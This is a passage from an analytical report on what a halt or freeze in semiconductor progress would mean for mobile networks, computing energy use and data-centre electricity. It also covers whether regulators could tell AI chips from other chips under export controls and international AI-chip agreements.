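| 33% | Average growth, 2019–26 | 17 times |

Ericsson sells network equipment and benefits from high forecasts, but traffic has recently grown faster than the company expected. Computer Weekly's *Uplink traffic gains momentum as 5G subscriptions top three billion* reports that traffic grew by 22% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of India and North America.

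AI has so far contributed little to the growth in mobile traffic. Wood (2026), in *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, rules it out as the cause of the recent acceleration. On one network that Ericsson studied, generative AI apps increased their share of traffic fivefold in 18 months, but only to 0.31%, according to infoWire.pl's *Raport Ericsson Mobility* (2026).

Even under the slower forecasts, networks would need several times as much equipment, so a long halt would strain them. Customers would lose much less than one would expect from the traffic figures, because video makes up 77% of mobile traffic and people can watch it at lower resolution. A halt would also reduce demand, since phones would stop getting the better chips that make sharper video and new apps possible.

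### What networks could gain without better chips

Phone companies have several ways to carry more data, and a halt would block only some of them.

| Way to carry more data | Needs better chips? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Use spare fibres or lay new ones | No | Cost of digging |
| Build more base stations of existing designs | No | Finding and paying for sites |
| Use more radio frequencies | Not if existing phones support them | Other users already occupy them |
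| Send more data through each fibre | Partly, alongside better optical parts | Shannon's limit |
| Move to 6G, the next mobile standard | Yes | Replacing phones and base stations |

The Intelsat record suggests that satellite capacity can grow a great deal without better chips. The satellites of 2001–03 had about 800 times the capacity of those of 1965. The number of transponders rose 122-fold, as satellites became larger and more powerful and used more frequencies, while the number of calls per transponder rose less than sevenfold. Better electronics probably helped with the larger satellites too, so the rise in calls per transponder understates what chips contributed.

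Fibre has depended far more on equipment. Abdirahman and colleagues report that the data rate of widely installed systems rose about a millionfold from 1980 to 2015, or 48% a year, while the cost of installing fibre, which is mostly construction, hardly changed. Better equipment let companies add capacity with less digging. Under a halt they would have to dig more, and construction is getting more expensive. According to the price index in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment in structures*, the cost of communication structures rose 30% from 2020 to 2024, faster than prices in general.

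6G would be the clearest loss, but the loss would grow slowly. Ericsson expects only 590 million 6G subscriptions by the end of 2032, compared with 3.4 billion for 5G today. Extra spectrum could make up for some of the loss. If regulators doubled the spectrum that existing phones can use, the network in the example would need about 3,100 base stations after ten years instead of 6,200. Frequencies that existing phones can't receive would require new radio chips, and a government enforcing a halt would have to decide whether a chip that works on a different frequency but is no faster counts as an improvement.

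## Energy used per computation

A halt would stop chips from becoming more energy-efficient, but it could either raise or lower computing's total electricity use. If demand for computing kept growing as fast as before, data centres in 2035 could need about three to fourteen times as much electricity as they would without a halt. If demand depends mainly on price, they might need less, because people would do far less computing.

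### Why smaller transistors use less energy

Turning a transistor on or off moves a small electric charge. The energy this takes is roughly:

energy per switch = capacitance × voltage²

Smaller transistors have less capacitance, and until the early 2000s engineers could also lower the voltage at each new process node. Cutting both by 30% reduced the energy per switch by about 66%. Once the voltage was almost fixed, each new node reduced that energy by only about 30%. TSMC's 2 nm chips use 25–30% less power than their predecessors at the same speed, which is consistent with this smaller reduction.

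Koomey's law is the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's observation that the number of computations per unit of electricity doubles at regular intervals. In 2011 Koomey and colleagues estimated that it had doubled about every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age. At that rate, the battery capacity a device needs for a fixed amount of computing halves about every year and a half. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) suggested that this trend might matter even more than Moore's law as battery-powered devices spread.

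The doubling time for the energy efficiency of computing has since lengthened. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that after 2000 it was 2.6 years. Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, attributes the slowdown to the end of voltage reductions. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) reports slightly faster improvement for supercomputers. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year.

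| | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at full speed, mid-1940s to 2000 | 1.6 years | 76 times |
| Computers at full speed, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| Most efficient supercomputers, 2008–23 | 2.3 years | 21 times |
| AI hardware, recent years | 2.1 years | 29 times |

A 100-fold gain in energy efficiency would take 17 years if efficiency doubled every 2.6 years. Thompson and colleagues estimate that such a gain would be worth about $400 billion to the US economy.

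Future gains may come more slowly. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) shows the record for supercomputer efficiency rising from 4.5 billion calculations per second per watt in 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, with little improvement in the latest rankings. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for today's transistor technology at around 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation and describes the best systems as approaching it. If that is right, further large gains will need new kinds of device, and a halt would prevent less improvement than the table suggests.

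Efficiency at full speed matters less for a laptop, which spends most of its time idle or asleep. Koomey found that between 2008 and 2016, efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at full speed. A halt would end both kinds of improvement.

### Why data centres used little more electricity from 2010 to 2018

Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did far more computing with little extra electricity. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a study by Koomey, Masanet and three others that counted compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers. The number of instances rose by 550% over that period, while electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), so electricity per instance fell by 84%.

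Better chips were only one of the causes. The easiest other cause to separate is the reduction in cooling and other overheads. Engineers measure these overheads by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. Average PUE fell by 25%, which alone would have cut electricity per instance by a quarter. Moving work into larger facilities helps reduce overheads. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient facility run by a big cloud company, but over 30% in some data centres that businesses run for themselves.

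The contributions of chips and virtualisation are harder to separate. Servers' energy intensity fell to a quarter of its 2010 level. Virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several, helped to cut the number of servers per workload to a fifth. Multiplying these two gains by the gain from PUE would give a 27-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was about sixfold. The gains overlap because a faster server can host more virtual machines.

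Chips can therefore account for at most a fourfold improvement, and probably less, since servers also save energy by spending less time idle. If chips accounted for the full fourfold improvement, a halt in 2010 would have left data centres using around 800 TWh in 2018.

Some of the other savings can't be repeated. Google's data centres already have an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, so eliminating all remaining overhead would cut their energy use by only about 8%.

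The flat total is also less certain than it looks. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton considers only two research groups' global estimates credible. One group is Masanet's. The other estimated that data centers used 350–500 TWh of electricity in 2021, while the IEA estimated 240–340 TWh for 2022.

### How much electricity data centres use now

Data centre electricity use has since started growing again. It reached 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh, 50% more than the year before.

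Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares the IEA's total with S&P Global's figure of 788 TWh. Cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, probably explains almost two-thirds of the gap.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The US share is already higher, at roughly 4.5% (Marshall 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that the US share could reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, by the electricity industry research institute EPRI, gives a range of 9% to 17%.

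### Ten years with frozen efficiency

Electricity use depends on how much computing people do and how much electricity each computation needs:

electricity after t years = electricity today × ((1 + growth in computing) ÷ (1 + gain in efficiency))<sup>t</sup>

Under a halt, the efficiency gain is zero, except from replacing old machines with the best existing ones. The table starts from 485 TWh in 2025 and compares two hypothetical cases. A 10% yearly gain is about what chipmakers would get from a new node every three years if each node cut power use by 25–30%. A 30% yearly gain matches the 2.6-year doubling time. With the growth rates used for computing, both cases end near the IEA's main projection for 2035, which works out to about 1,170 TWh.

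| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing | 20% | 42% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency without a halt | 10% | 30% |
| Electricity in 2035 without a halt | 1,160 TWh | 1,170 TWh |
| Electricity in 2035 with a halt | 3,000 TWh | 16,200 TWh |
| Electricity bill in 2035 without a halt | $175 billion | $175 billion |
| Electricity bill in 2035 with a halt | $450 billion | $2.4 trillion |

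The bills are calculated at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the low end of the range that Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives for average US prices since 2000. Large customers often pay less.

In the slower case, a halt raises costs by about $275 billion a year, or 0.25% of today's world GDP. In the faster case, data centres would need more than half as much electricity as the world used in 2025. Nobody would build that many power stations, so people would have to use less computing.

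*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn et al., 2026) gets a much less alarming result from a detailed model of the US energy system. With energy per computation fixed, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity. But that means AI computing only doubles in twenty years, growing about 3.5% a year, which seems far too slow. When efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, close to the rate for supercomputers, electricity use falls to levels the paper calls implausibly low. This also suggests that the model includes too little growth in demand.

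#### What software could save

Programmers could keep saving electricity during a halt. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the energy used for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier.

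Google has reason to choose a flattering measure of its own product, and its energy figure for Gemini is narrow. The figure excludes training and reflects whichever model handles the median prompt by energy use. Google can therefore lower it by moving simple questions to a smaller model, even if difficult questions use as much electricity as before. Our World in Data cites an IEA estimate of around 50 watt-hours for a request to an AI agent that reasons through a task, about 200 times the Gemini figure. If semiconductor progress halted, software savings could therefore offset much of the effect on existing services while people moved to more demanding ones.

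### Whether a halt would raise or lower electricity use

Both cases in the frozen-efficiency table assume that people would want as much computing under a halt as on the baseline path, even though it would cost far more. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient coal engines had increased coal use, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies this argument, known as the rebound effect or Jevons' paradox, to computing. Cheaper computation has encouraged larger models and heavier use, so efficiency has not kept total energy use down.

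The strength of the effect depends on how much more computing people buy when its price falls by 1%. The table shows the faster case again, assuming that a dollar would have bought 30% more computing each year without a halt and that a halt would stop this price fall too. Without a halt, there would be 33 times as much computing in 2035 as in 2025 in every row, and it would use 1,170 TWh.

| Extra computing bought when the price falls 1% | Computing in 2035 under a halt, relative to 2025 | Electricity in 2035 under a halt |
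|---|---|---|
| None | 33 times | 16,200 TWh |
| 0.5% | 9 times | 4,400 TWh |
| 1% | 2.4 times | 1,170 TWh |
| 1.2% | 1.4 times | 690 TWh |

At 1%, the halt doesn't change electricity use, but people do 93% less computing than they would without it. At 1.2%, electricity use is 41% lower and computing is 96% lower. The rebound objection is therefore correct that a halt might save electricity, but it would do so by reducing the services people get from computing.

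The best direct evidence supports the lower half of the table. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that demand for language models rises by slightly more than 1% when prices fall by 1%. It concludes that there is little scope for Jevons' paradox, since at that level efficiency gains leave total energy use roughly unchanged. The estimate is preliminary. It could be too high because customers who switch between sellers of the same model make total demand look more responsive than it is, or too low because people may find new uses over several years that a short-run estimate misses.

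Kim and colleagues found that varying the price response changed electricity use by no more than 5%. This is weak evidence against a rebound, because they held efficiency fixed, so computing never became much cheaper.

Lower electricity use per computation would cause little rebound by itself. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of computing, halving the electricity needed per computation cuts the total cost by only 5%. If people respond by doing about 5% more computing, electricity use still falls by 47%. Most of the rebound comes from chips also doing more computing per dollar, and a halt would stop that improvement as well.

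If demand responds this strongly, most of the cost of a halt would come from computing that people never do. The earlier estimates of lost output already include much of that loss, along with any extra spending on electricity, so adding either to them would involve double counting.

### The proposal for speed limits on chips

In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, an essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Burns (2024) argues that governments should limit how densely manufacturers pack transistors. Burns proposes "computational sufficiency", meaning as much computing as society needs and no more. Burns argues that the race for density created a heat problem that the industry has patched with increasingly elaborate cooling, and that a limit could save energy, cut costs and let new companies into the market.

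Burns accepts that computing became more efficient as density rose, but treats this as a coincidence and suggests that engineers who aimed to save energy would have built different machines. The formula for energy per switch supports only part of this argument, because smaller transistors have less capacitance and so need less energy to switch. A limit on density would therefore block one of the main ways to save electricity, and would lower total use only if people also did much less computing.

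A literal speed limit on chips could save electricity, but owners would need more chips to do the same work. A chip that runs more slowly can often use a lower voltage, and cutting the voltage by 10% reduces the energy per switch by 19%. Burns mentions "slow computing" as a path the industry didn't take, but doesn't propose a specific limit or estimate what one would save.

### Energy savings outside computing

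Chips also save energy in machines that do little computing, and most of these savings don't depend on advanced nodes. An electric motor that drives a fan wastes power if it always runs at full speed. The power a fan needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so at 80% speed it needs about half the power. A controller that adjusts the speed uses a simple microcontroller and some power transistors, which switch large currents. Manufacturers make both on old production lines, and factories could keep installing them throughout a halt.

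Electric vehicles also rely on power transistors, which convert the battery's direct current into alternating current for the motor. Silicon carbide versions waste less energy than silicon ones, and neither kind needs features a few nanometres wide. A ban on new process nodes would therefore not affect improvements in these transistors, but a halt to progress in all chips would stop those improvements unless governments exempted power electronics. The computers that help a car steer itself benefit from advanced nodes, but their main purpose is not to save energy.

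AI could also save energy, for example by running heating systems and factories more efficiently. The IEA estimates that proven uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than seven times what data centres use now. According to Ostrovsky, many of the savings in heating, cooling and electricity grids would come from traditional machine learning rather than large language models, so existing chips could probably handle much of the work. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI, and they could still train their staff during a halt.

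## Whether AI chips can be told apart from other chips

Inspectors could fairly easily tell today's AI chips from phone and laptop chips. Gaming cards and supercomputer chips are harder to distinguish because they do much the same arithmetic as AI chips. Telling chips apart would also get harder over time, because other chips would catch up while AI chips were frozen.

The case for a freeze depends on whether a rule can stop improvement in the chips that matter for frontier AI (the most capable models) without stopping it in other chips. Such a rule could fail by missing chips that matter or by restricting chips that don't. It also has to work for as long as the freeze lasts, even though chip designers will know exactly what it restricts. If the rule sorts finished chips correctly, governments will still have to decide whether to allow a new process node that would improve both AI chips and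 phone chips.

### Six tests on five devices

US export rules measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

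The table applies six possible tests to five devices, using approximate figures from manufacturers' specifications. The laptop and phone are 2024 models, and their TPP covers only the built-in AI accelerator. The supercomputer is Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs.

| Test | H100 | RTX 4090 gaming card | Laptop with AI accelerator | Phone | One Fugaku processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 5,300 | 380 | 280 | 220 |
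| TPP per square millimetre | 19 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 3,350 | 1,010 | 140 | 60 | 1,020 |
| Links to other chips, GB per second | 900 | 64 | a few | a few | tens |
| Price | $30,000–40,000 | $1,599 | $1,000 | $999 | not sold separately |
| Usual place of use | data centre | home | home or office | anywhere | research institute |

The H100 does arithmetic about 40 times as fast as the laptop but only three times as fast as the gaming card. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the advantage of AI chips over ordinary consumer processors at tens to thousands of times. A gap that large should allow a limit on arithmetic speed to spare laptops, but the comparison leaves out the gaming card, where such a limit would first cause trouble.

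A limit on performance density, or arithmetic per square millimetre, stops manufacturers from avoiding a TPP limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A quarter-size H100 would have a TPP of 3,960, but its density would still be 19. However, smaller transistors raise density even when the design doesn't change, so a strict density limit would work much like a limit on process nodes and would affect phones.

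Memory bandwidth matters because an AI chip has to keep reading a model's billions of stored numbers. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which phones and laptops lack. But the processor in the Fugaku supercomputer also uses HBM, as did some gaming cards that AMD sold between 2015 and 2019. Some AI chips, including those from Groq and Cerebras, have stored data on the chip instead of using HBM.

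The speed of the links between chips most clearly separates AI chips from other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The H100's links carry 900 GB a second, 14 times as much as the gaming card's, and phones don't need to exchange data with each other at anything near that speed.

Price helps to identify AI chips, but a rule based on it would work poorly. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, points out that a device costing less than $40,000 is very unlikely to contain an H100. But the RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about six times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100, and a seller could escape a price limit by cutting the price. Classifying chips by where they are used has a similar weakness, because Nvidia puts the same silicon design in the RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a data-centre accelerator.

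Supercomputers are the hardest to distinguish from AI hardware. By TPP, a Fugaku processor is weaker than a phone, but the machine has nearly 159,000 of them, which together match about 2,200 H100s. El Capitan, which the United States built mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 processors that each nearly match an H100 and use HBM. Testing the hardware cannot show that its owners want it for physics rather than AI.

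A rule could cover only chips that combine high TPP, HBM and fast links. It would cover the H100 and none of the consumer devices in the table, but a designer could avoid it by giving up one of the three features. A rule that covered chips with any one of these features would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover more gaming cards. The US has tried versions of both rules in its export controls.

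### What happened to earlier limits

#### Computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, whose speed it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, selling a computer to a civilian buyer in countries such as China or Russia required a licence if it exceeded 7,000 MTOPS. The limit for military buyers was 2,000.

Ordinary computers soon reached the lower limit. In 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop fast enough to fall under the controls, and advertised it as a supercomputer. The government raised the limits repeatedly, and by 2002 a single limit of 190,000 MTOPS had replaced both. That was 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier, an increase of about 73% a year.

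Raising the limits made sense for an export control, which was meant to keep other countries some distance behind. A freeze can't use the same remedy, because if governments raised the limit on AI chips whenever gaming cards approached it, AI chips would be improving again.

#### AI chips since 2022

The rules for AI chips have changed what they measure several times.

| Rule | Main test | What followed |
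|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | High TPP and fast links together | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | High TPP alone, or a lower TPP with high density | The rule caught the RTX 4090, and Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 D and H20 to fall below the limits |
| December 2024 | Advanced HBM added to the controls | Chinese firms lost legal access to an important component |
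| January 2026 | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB a second | US officials consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached its limits on both computing speed and link speed. Nvidia's A100 did, so the company cut its link speed from 600 to 400 GB a second, kept its computing speed the same and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with link speed cut by about half. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models of its time, so the slower links did not prevent serious AI training.

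In 2023 the government dropped the link test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which included Nvidia's flagship gaming card, the RTX 4090. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, lists the need for permission to export some consumer cards as one of the burdens this change placed on US firms. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700. The next flagship, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700, and its Chinese version has a TPP of 4,750.

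Most gaming cards are still exempt from US export controls. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some of them can handle demanding computing work, which makes them possible substitutes for data-centre GPUs.

The H20 is a more worrying precedent. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a limit of 2,400 for data-centre chips of its density, but its memory bandwidth, about 4,000 GB a second, was higher than the H100's. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 could match or beat the banned H100 at that task. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales to resume that summer.

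A product just below the limit can be consistent with a freeze, which is meant to hold performance steady. The RTX 4090 D and its successor, for example, have almost the same TPP. But designers can still improve something the rule doesn't measure, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory. A freeze would therefore need to limit arithmetic, memory and links together, and regulators would need to be able to add new limits quickly.

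The January 2026 rule uses two of those measures and shows that limits can change for reasons unrelated to technology. The H100, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China in 2023, is below both new limits.

Measuring a chip's performance is the easier part of telling AI chips from other chips. According to Alexander, the January 2026 rules already require an outside laboratory to confirm that chips don't exceed their reported performance. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, so inspectors would have few designs to check.

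### What the proposals would restrict

#### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They define AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, together with other hardware that could effectively be repurposed for it. They acknowledge that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other chips, and leave a more precise definition to an annex.

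The agreement therefore relies on cluster size. Any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a total TPP of 253,440) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the agreement requires monitoring of a training run, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the level at which it bans training.

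This limit solves much of the problem with gaming cards, because hardly anyone owns enough of them to reach it. Reaching it takes about 48 RTX 4090s or 38 RTX 5090s, which an internet café or a university laboratory could have.

The wording would still need work. Scher and colleagues count neural processing units, the AI accelerators in phones and laptops, as AI chips, and treat chips in the same place as a cluster. Read literally, these definitions would require international monitoring of a warehouse with about 900 new phones. An annex could easily exclude boxed, switched-off phones and treat an office full of laptops differently from a rack of servers.

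Supercomputers would get no such relief, because the agreement lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. Their owners could keep using them under inspection. If a freeze were added, weather services and physicists who rely on GPUs would be stuck with 2026 hardware, just like AI companies.

Monitoring clusters doesn't stop chips from improving. The agreement's production rules mostly require tracking new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, although governments could also limit how many are made. Scher and colleagues expect small effects on other products, because current AI chips are easy to recognise by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Countries in the agreement could trade other advanced chips freely.

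*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the book's website, goes further. It restricts research into better AI chip designs and "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". The design restriction is consistent with freezing only AI chips, but the fabrication restriction could come close to halting semiconductor progress, because a new process node can make both AI chips and other chips. The 2 nm node in the latest iPhone would probably count as AI-relevant, since a factory could also use it to make AI chips.

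The treaty's agency could class such research as controlled instead of banning it, which would let it continue under monitoring. Governments could also allow new nodes for phone chips while keeping AI chips on old ones. Scher and colleagues report that most AI chips used versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, so phones already tend to move to new nodes first. But a government that broke the agreement could then start making 2 nm AI chips in any factory that makes 2 nm phone chips.

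According to the book's website, governments could probably find and monitor the facilities that matter for AI, and prevent new ones, with "minimal impact on consumer hardware". That seems right, and a ban on new AI chip designs would probably do consumers little harm either. A ban on advances in fabrication would harm them much more, because phones and laptops depend on the same process nodes as AI chips.

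#### Plan A

Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The plan sets a generous cap on quantity and is neither a halt nor an AI-chip freeze. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the plan's text, gives the limits as fourfold growth in computing production each year and 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032.

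The plan is still useful here because it covers consumer devices. As Alexander describes it, training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers, linked together. No government could organise that in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and its participants used AI chips.

The plan addresses the risk of growth in consumer computing. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might limit it by selling tradable permits, require consumer chips that can't be used for AI training, or do both. If they did both, companies would need permits only for chips that could still be used for training. Alexander compares the permits to a tax and says nobody would need a licence to own a laptop.

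Alexander expects consumer computing to double by the mid-2030s if it keeps growing at its current rate. That fits the central guess of 10% annual growth for ordinary processors. At that rate, computing per device would double in about seven years, so total production would double even if sales stayed flat. At 30% a year, production would double before the end of 2029. Under Plan A, ordinary progress in phones and laptops could therefore lead to restrictions on them within a decade.

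A trigger based only on production also doesn't account for how much computing a dangerous model needs. Doubling the world's consumer computing would cut the share of it needed for today's frontier model from 5–10% to 2.5–5%. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI threefold each year. One year at that rate would cut the share to about 2–3%, even if consumer computing didn't grow. Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms, and its trigger makes sense only if that works.

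In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who supports the plan, warns that the separation between AI chips and other chips may not last. He expects chips and algorithms to keep improving until academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, and governments could then no longer verify each other's compliance. He writes that stopping this entirely might require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. Plan A aims to make AI safe within a decade or two, before academic-grade hardware reaches that point.

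### When ordinary devices would reach a fixed limit

Any fixed limit will eventually catch ordinary devices if they keep improving. The time this takes is:

years = ln(limit ÷ current performance) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

The next table gives the answer for two limits, the TPP of 4,800 in US export controls and the combined TPP of 253,440 for the MIRI agreement's 16 H100s. It starts from the RTX 5090 and from the 2024 laptop and phone in the first table.

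| Device | Years to 4,800, at 10% a year | At 30% a year | Years to 253,440, at 10% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | already above | already above | 38 | 14 |
| Laptop | 27 | 10 | 68 | 25 |
| Phone | 30 | 11 | 71 | 26 |

The faster rate looks more realistic for gaming cards. The TPP of Nvidia's flagship grew about 28% a year, from about 2,300 in 2020 to 6,700 in early 2025. Most of that growth came between 2020 and 2022, though, and growth from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 was only about 11% a year. For laptops and phones, even 30% could be too low for a few years, because manufacturers have only recently begun to compete on AI features.

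A limit on single chips set at the export-control level would therefore affect gamers immediately and laptop owners perhaps in the 2030s. The cluster limit would take much longer to affect anyone. It could plausibly last through a ten-year freeze, but a freeze of several decades would need a different rule.

AI chips stay ahead of consumer chips today because they are improving too. Companies are also buying many more of them, and Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months. A freeze would stop AI chips from improving while gaming cards continued to improve. If Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, were the best AI chip anyone could make, gaming cards improving at 28% a year would match it about seven years after the RTX 5090's launch. From then on, a ban on chips better than the B200 would also block further improvements in gaming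 cards.

A gamer whose card matches an AI chip still couldn't train a frontier model, because one card has far less computing power than a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. A limit on single chips would hurt consumers well before their devices became dangerous, so a limit on clusters fits the actual risk better.

Better algorithms could make consumer devices dangerous much sooner than better hardware could. Even a complete halt in chip progress would therefore not keep these devices safe for long unless AI research were also restricted. Suppose 16 H100s are just enough to do something dangerous today. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, a single RTX 5090 would be enough in a little over three years, and a 2024 laptop in about six. (This ignores memory, which would stop many models from fitting on one device.) The speed of algorithmic progress is Scher and colleagues' main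 reason for wanting to restrict AI research as well as chips.

### Whether chips can be made bad at AI

Consumer chips could keep improving during a freeze if they could do everything except train AI. But training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and so does much of graphics, engineering simulation and signal processing. A chip that can't multiply and add is useless, so a redesign can slow AI training but not prevent it.

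Designers could remove the circuits that multiply whole matrices at once. Nvidia's gaming cards had none before 2018. Without these circuits, the RTX 4090's fastest AI arithmetic would fall about eightfold, from about 660 trillion operations a second to about 83 trillion. Most graphics would run as fast as before, although games would lose the AI software that sharpens low-resolution images. The card's TPP would only halve, because the formula also counts 32-bit arithmetic, which the change would not affect. Regulators would need a measure based more closely on the arithmetic that AI training uses.

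An eightfold drop would take about eight years to make up if cards improved by 30% a year, and 22 years at 10%. Algorithms that each year needed a third as much computing as the year before would make it up in less than two years.

Phones and laptops would lose more than games would. Their AI accelerators recognise speech, translate text and clean up photographs without sending anything to a data centre. These tasks only require running trained models, but the same circuits could help train new ones.

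Another approach is to leave the circuits in and have the chip detect and slow down forbidden work. Nvidia tried this in 2021 with the RTX 3060, a gaming card that halved its own speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that turned the limiter off, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had found a way around it on other cards. AI training would also be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which was a single, well-known calculation, because training takes many forms and people could disguise it as something else.

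Slow links between chips look like the most promising restriction, because consumers would hardly notice them. Nvidia dropped its fast chip-to-chip connection from its top gaming card in 2022, and games run well on one card. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a device with slow links could keep its AI features and still be poorly suited to a training cluster. The links would have to be far slower than the H800's, which DeepSeek managed to work with.

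Researchers are trying to make training work over slow connections. The draft treaty on the book's website would restrict that research, along with methods designed for consumer hardware. If the researchers succeeded anyway, slow links would no longer offer much protection, and governments would be left with the more expensive option of making the chips themselves worse at arithmetic.

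## What freezing only AI chips would cost and do to other computing

If governments could tell AI chips from other chips, freezing only AI chips would probably do modest harm to phones and laptops. Slower progress in ordinary chips would reduce US output by about 1% after ten years, according to a rough calculation. The larger cost could be the loss of productivity growth from better AI, and published forecasts of that growth differ about fifteenfold.

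### Spending on AI and gains from AI

Five American technology companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. Building a data centre adds to GDP right away, even if nobody ever uses it, but buying an imported chip adds nothing because statisticians count the chip as investment and then subtract it as an import.

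Some of the most quoted figures for how much investment in data centres and information technology adds to US growth do not subtract imports. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports a calculation by the economist Jason Furman, who found almost no US growth in early 2025 outside this investment. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to such investment, also without subtracting imports.

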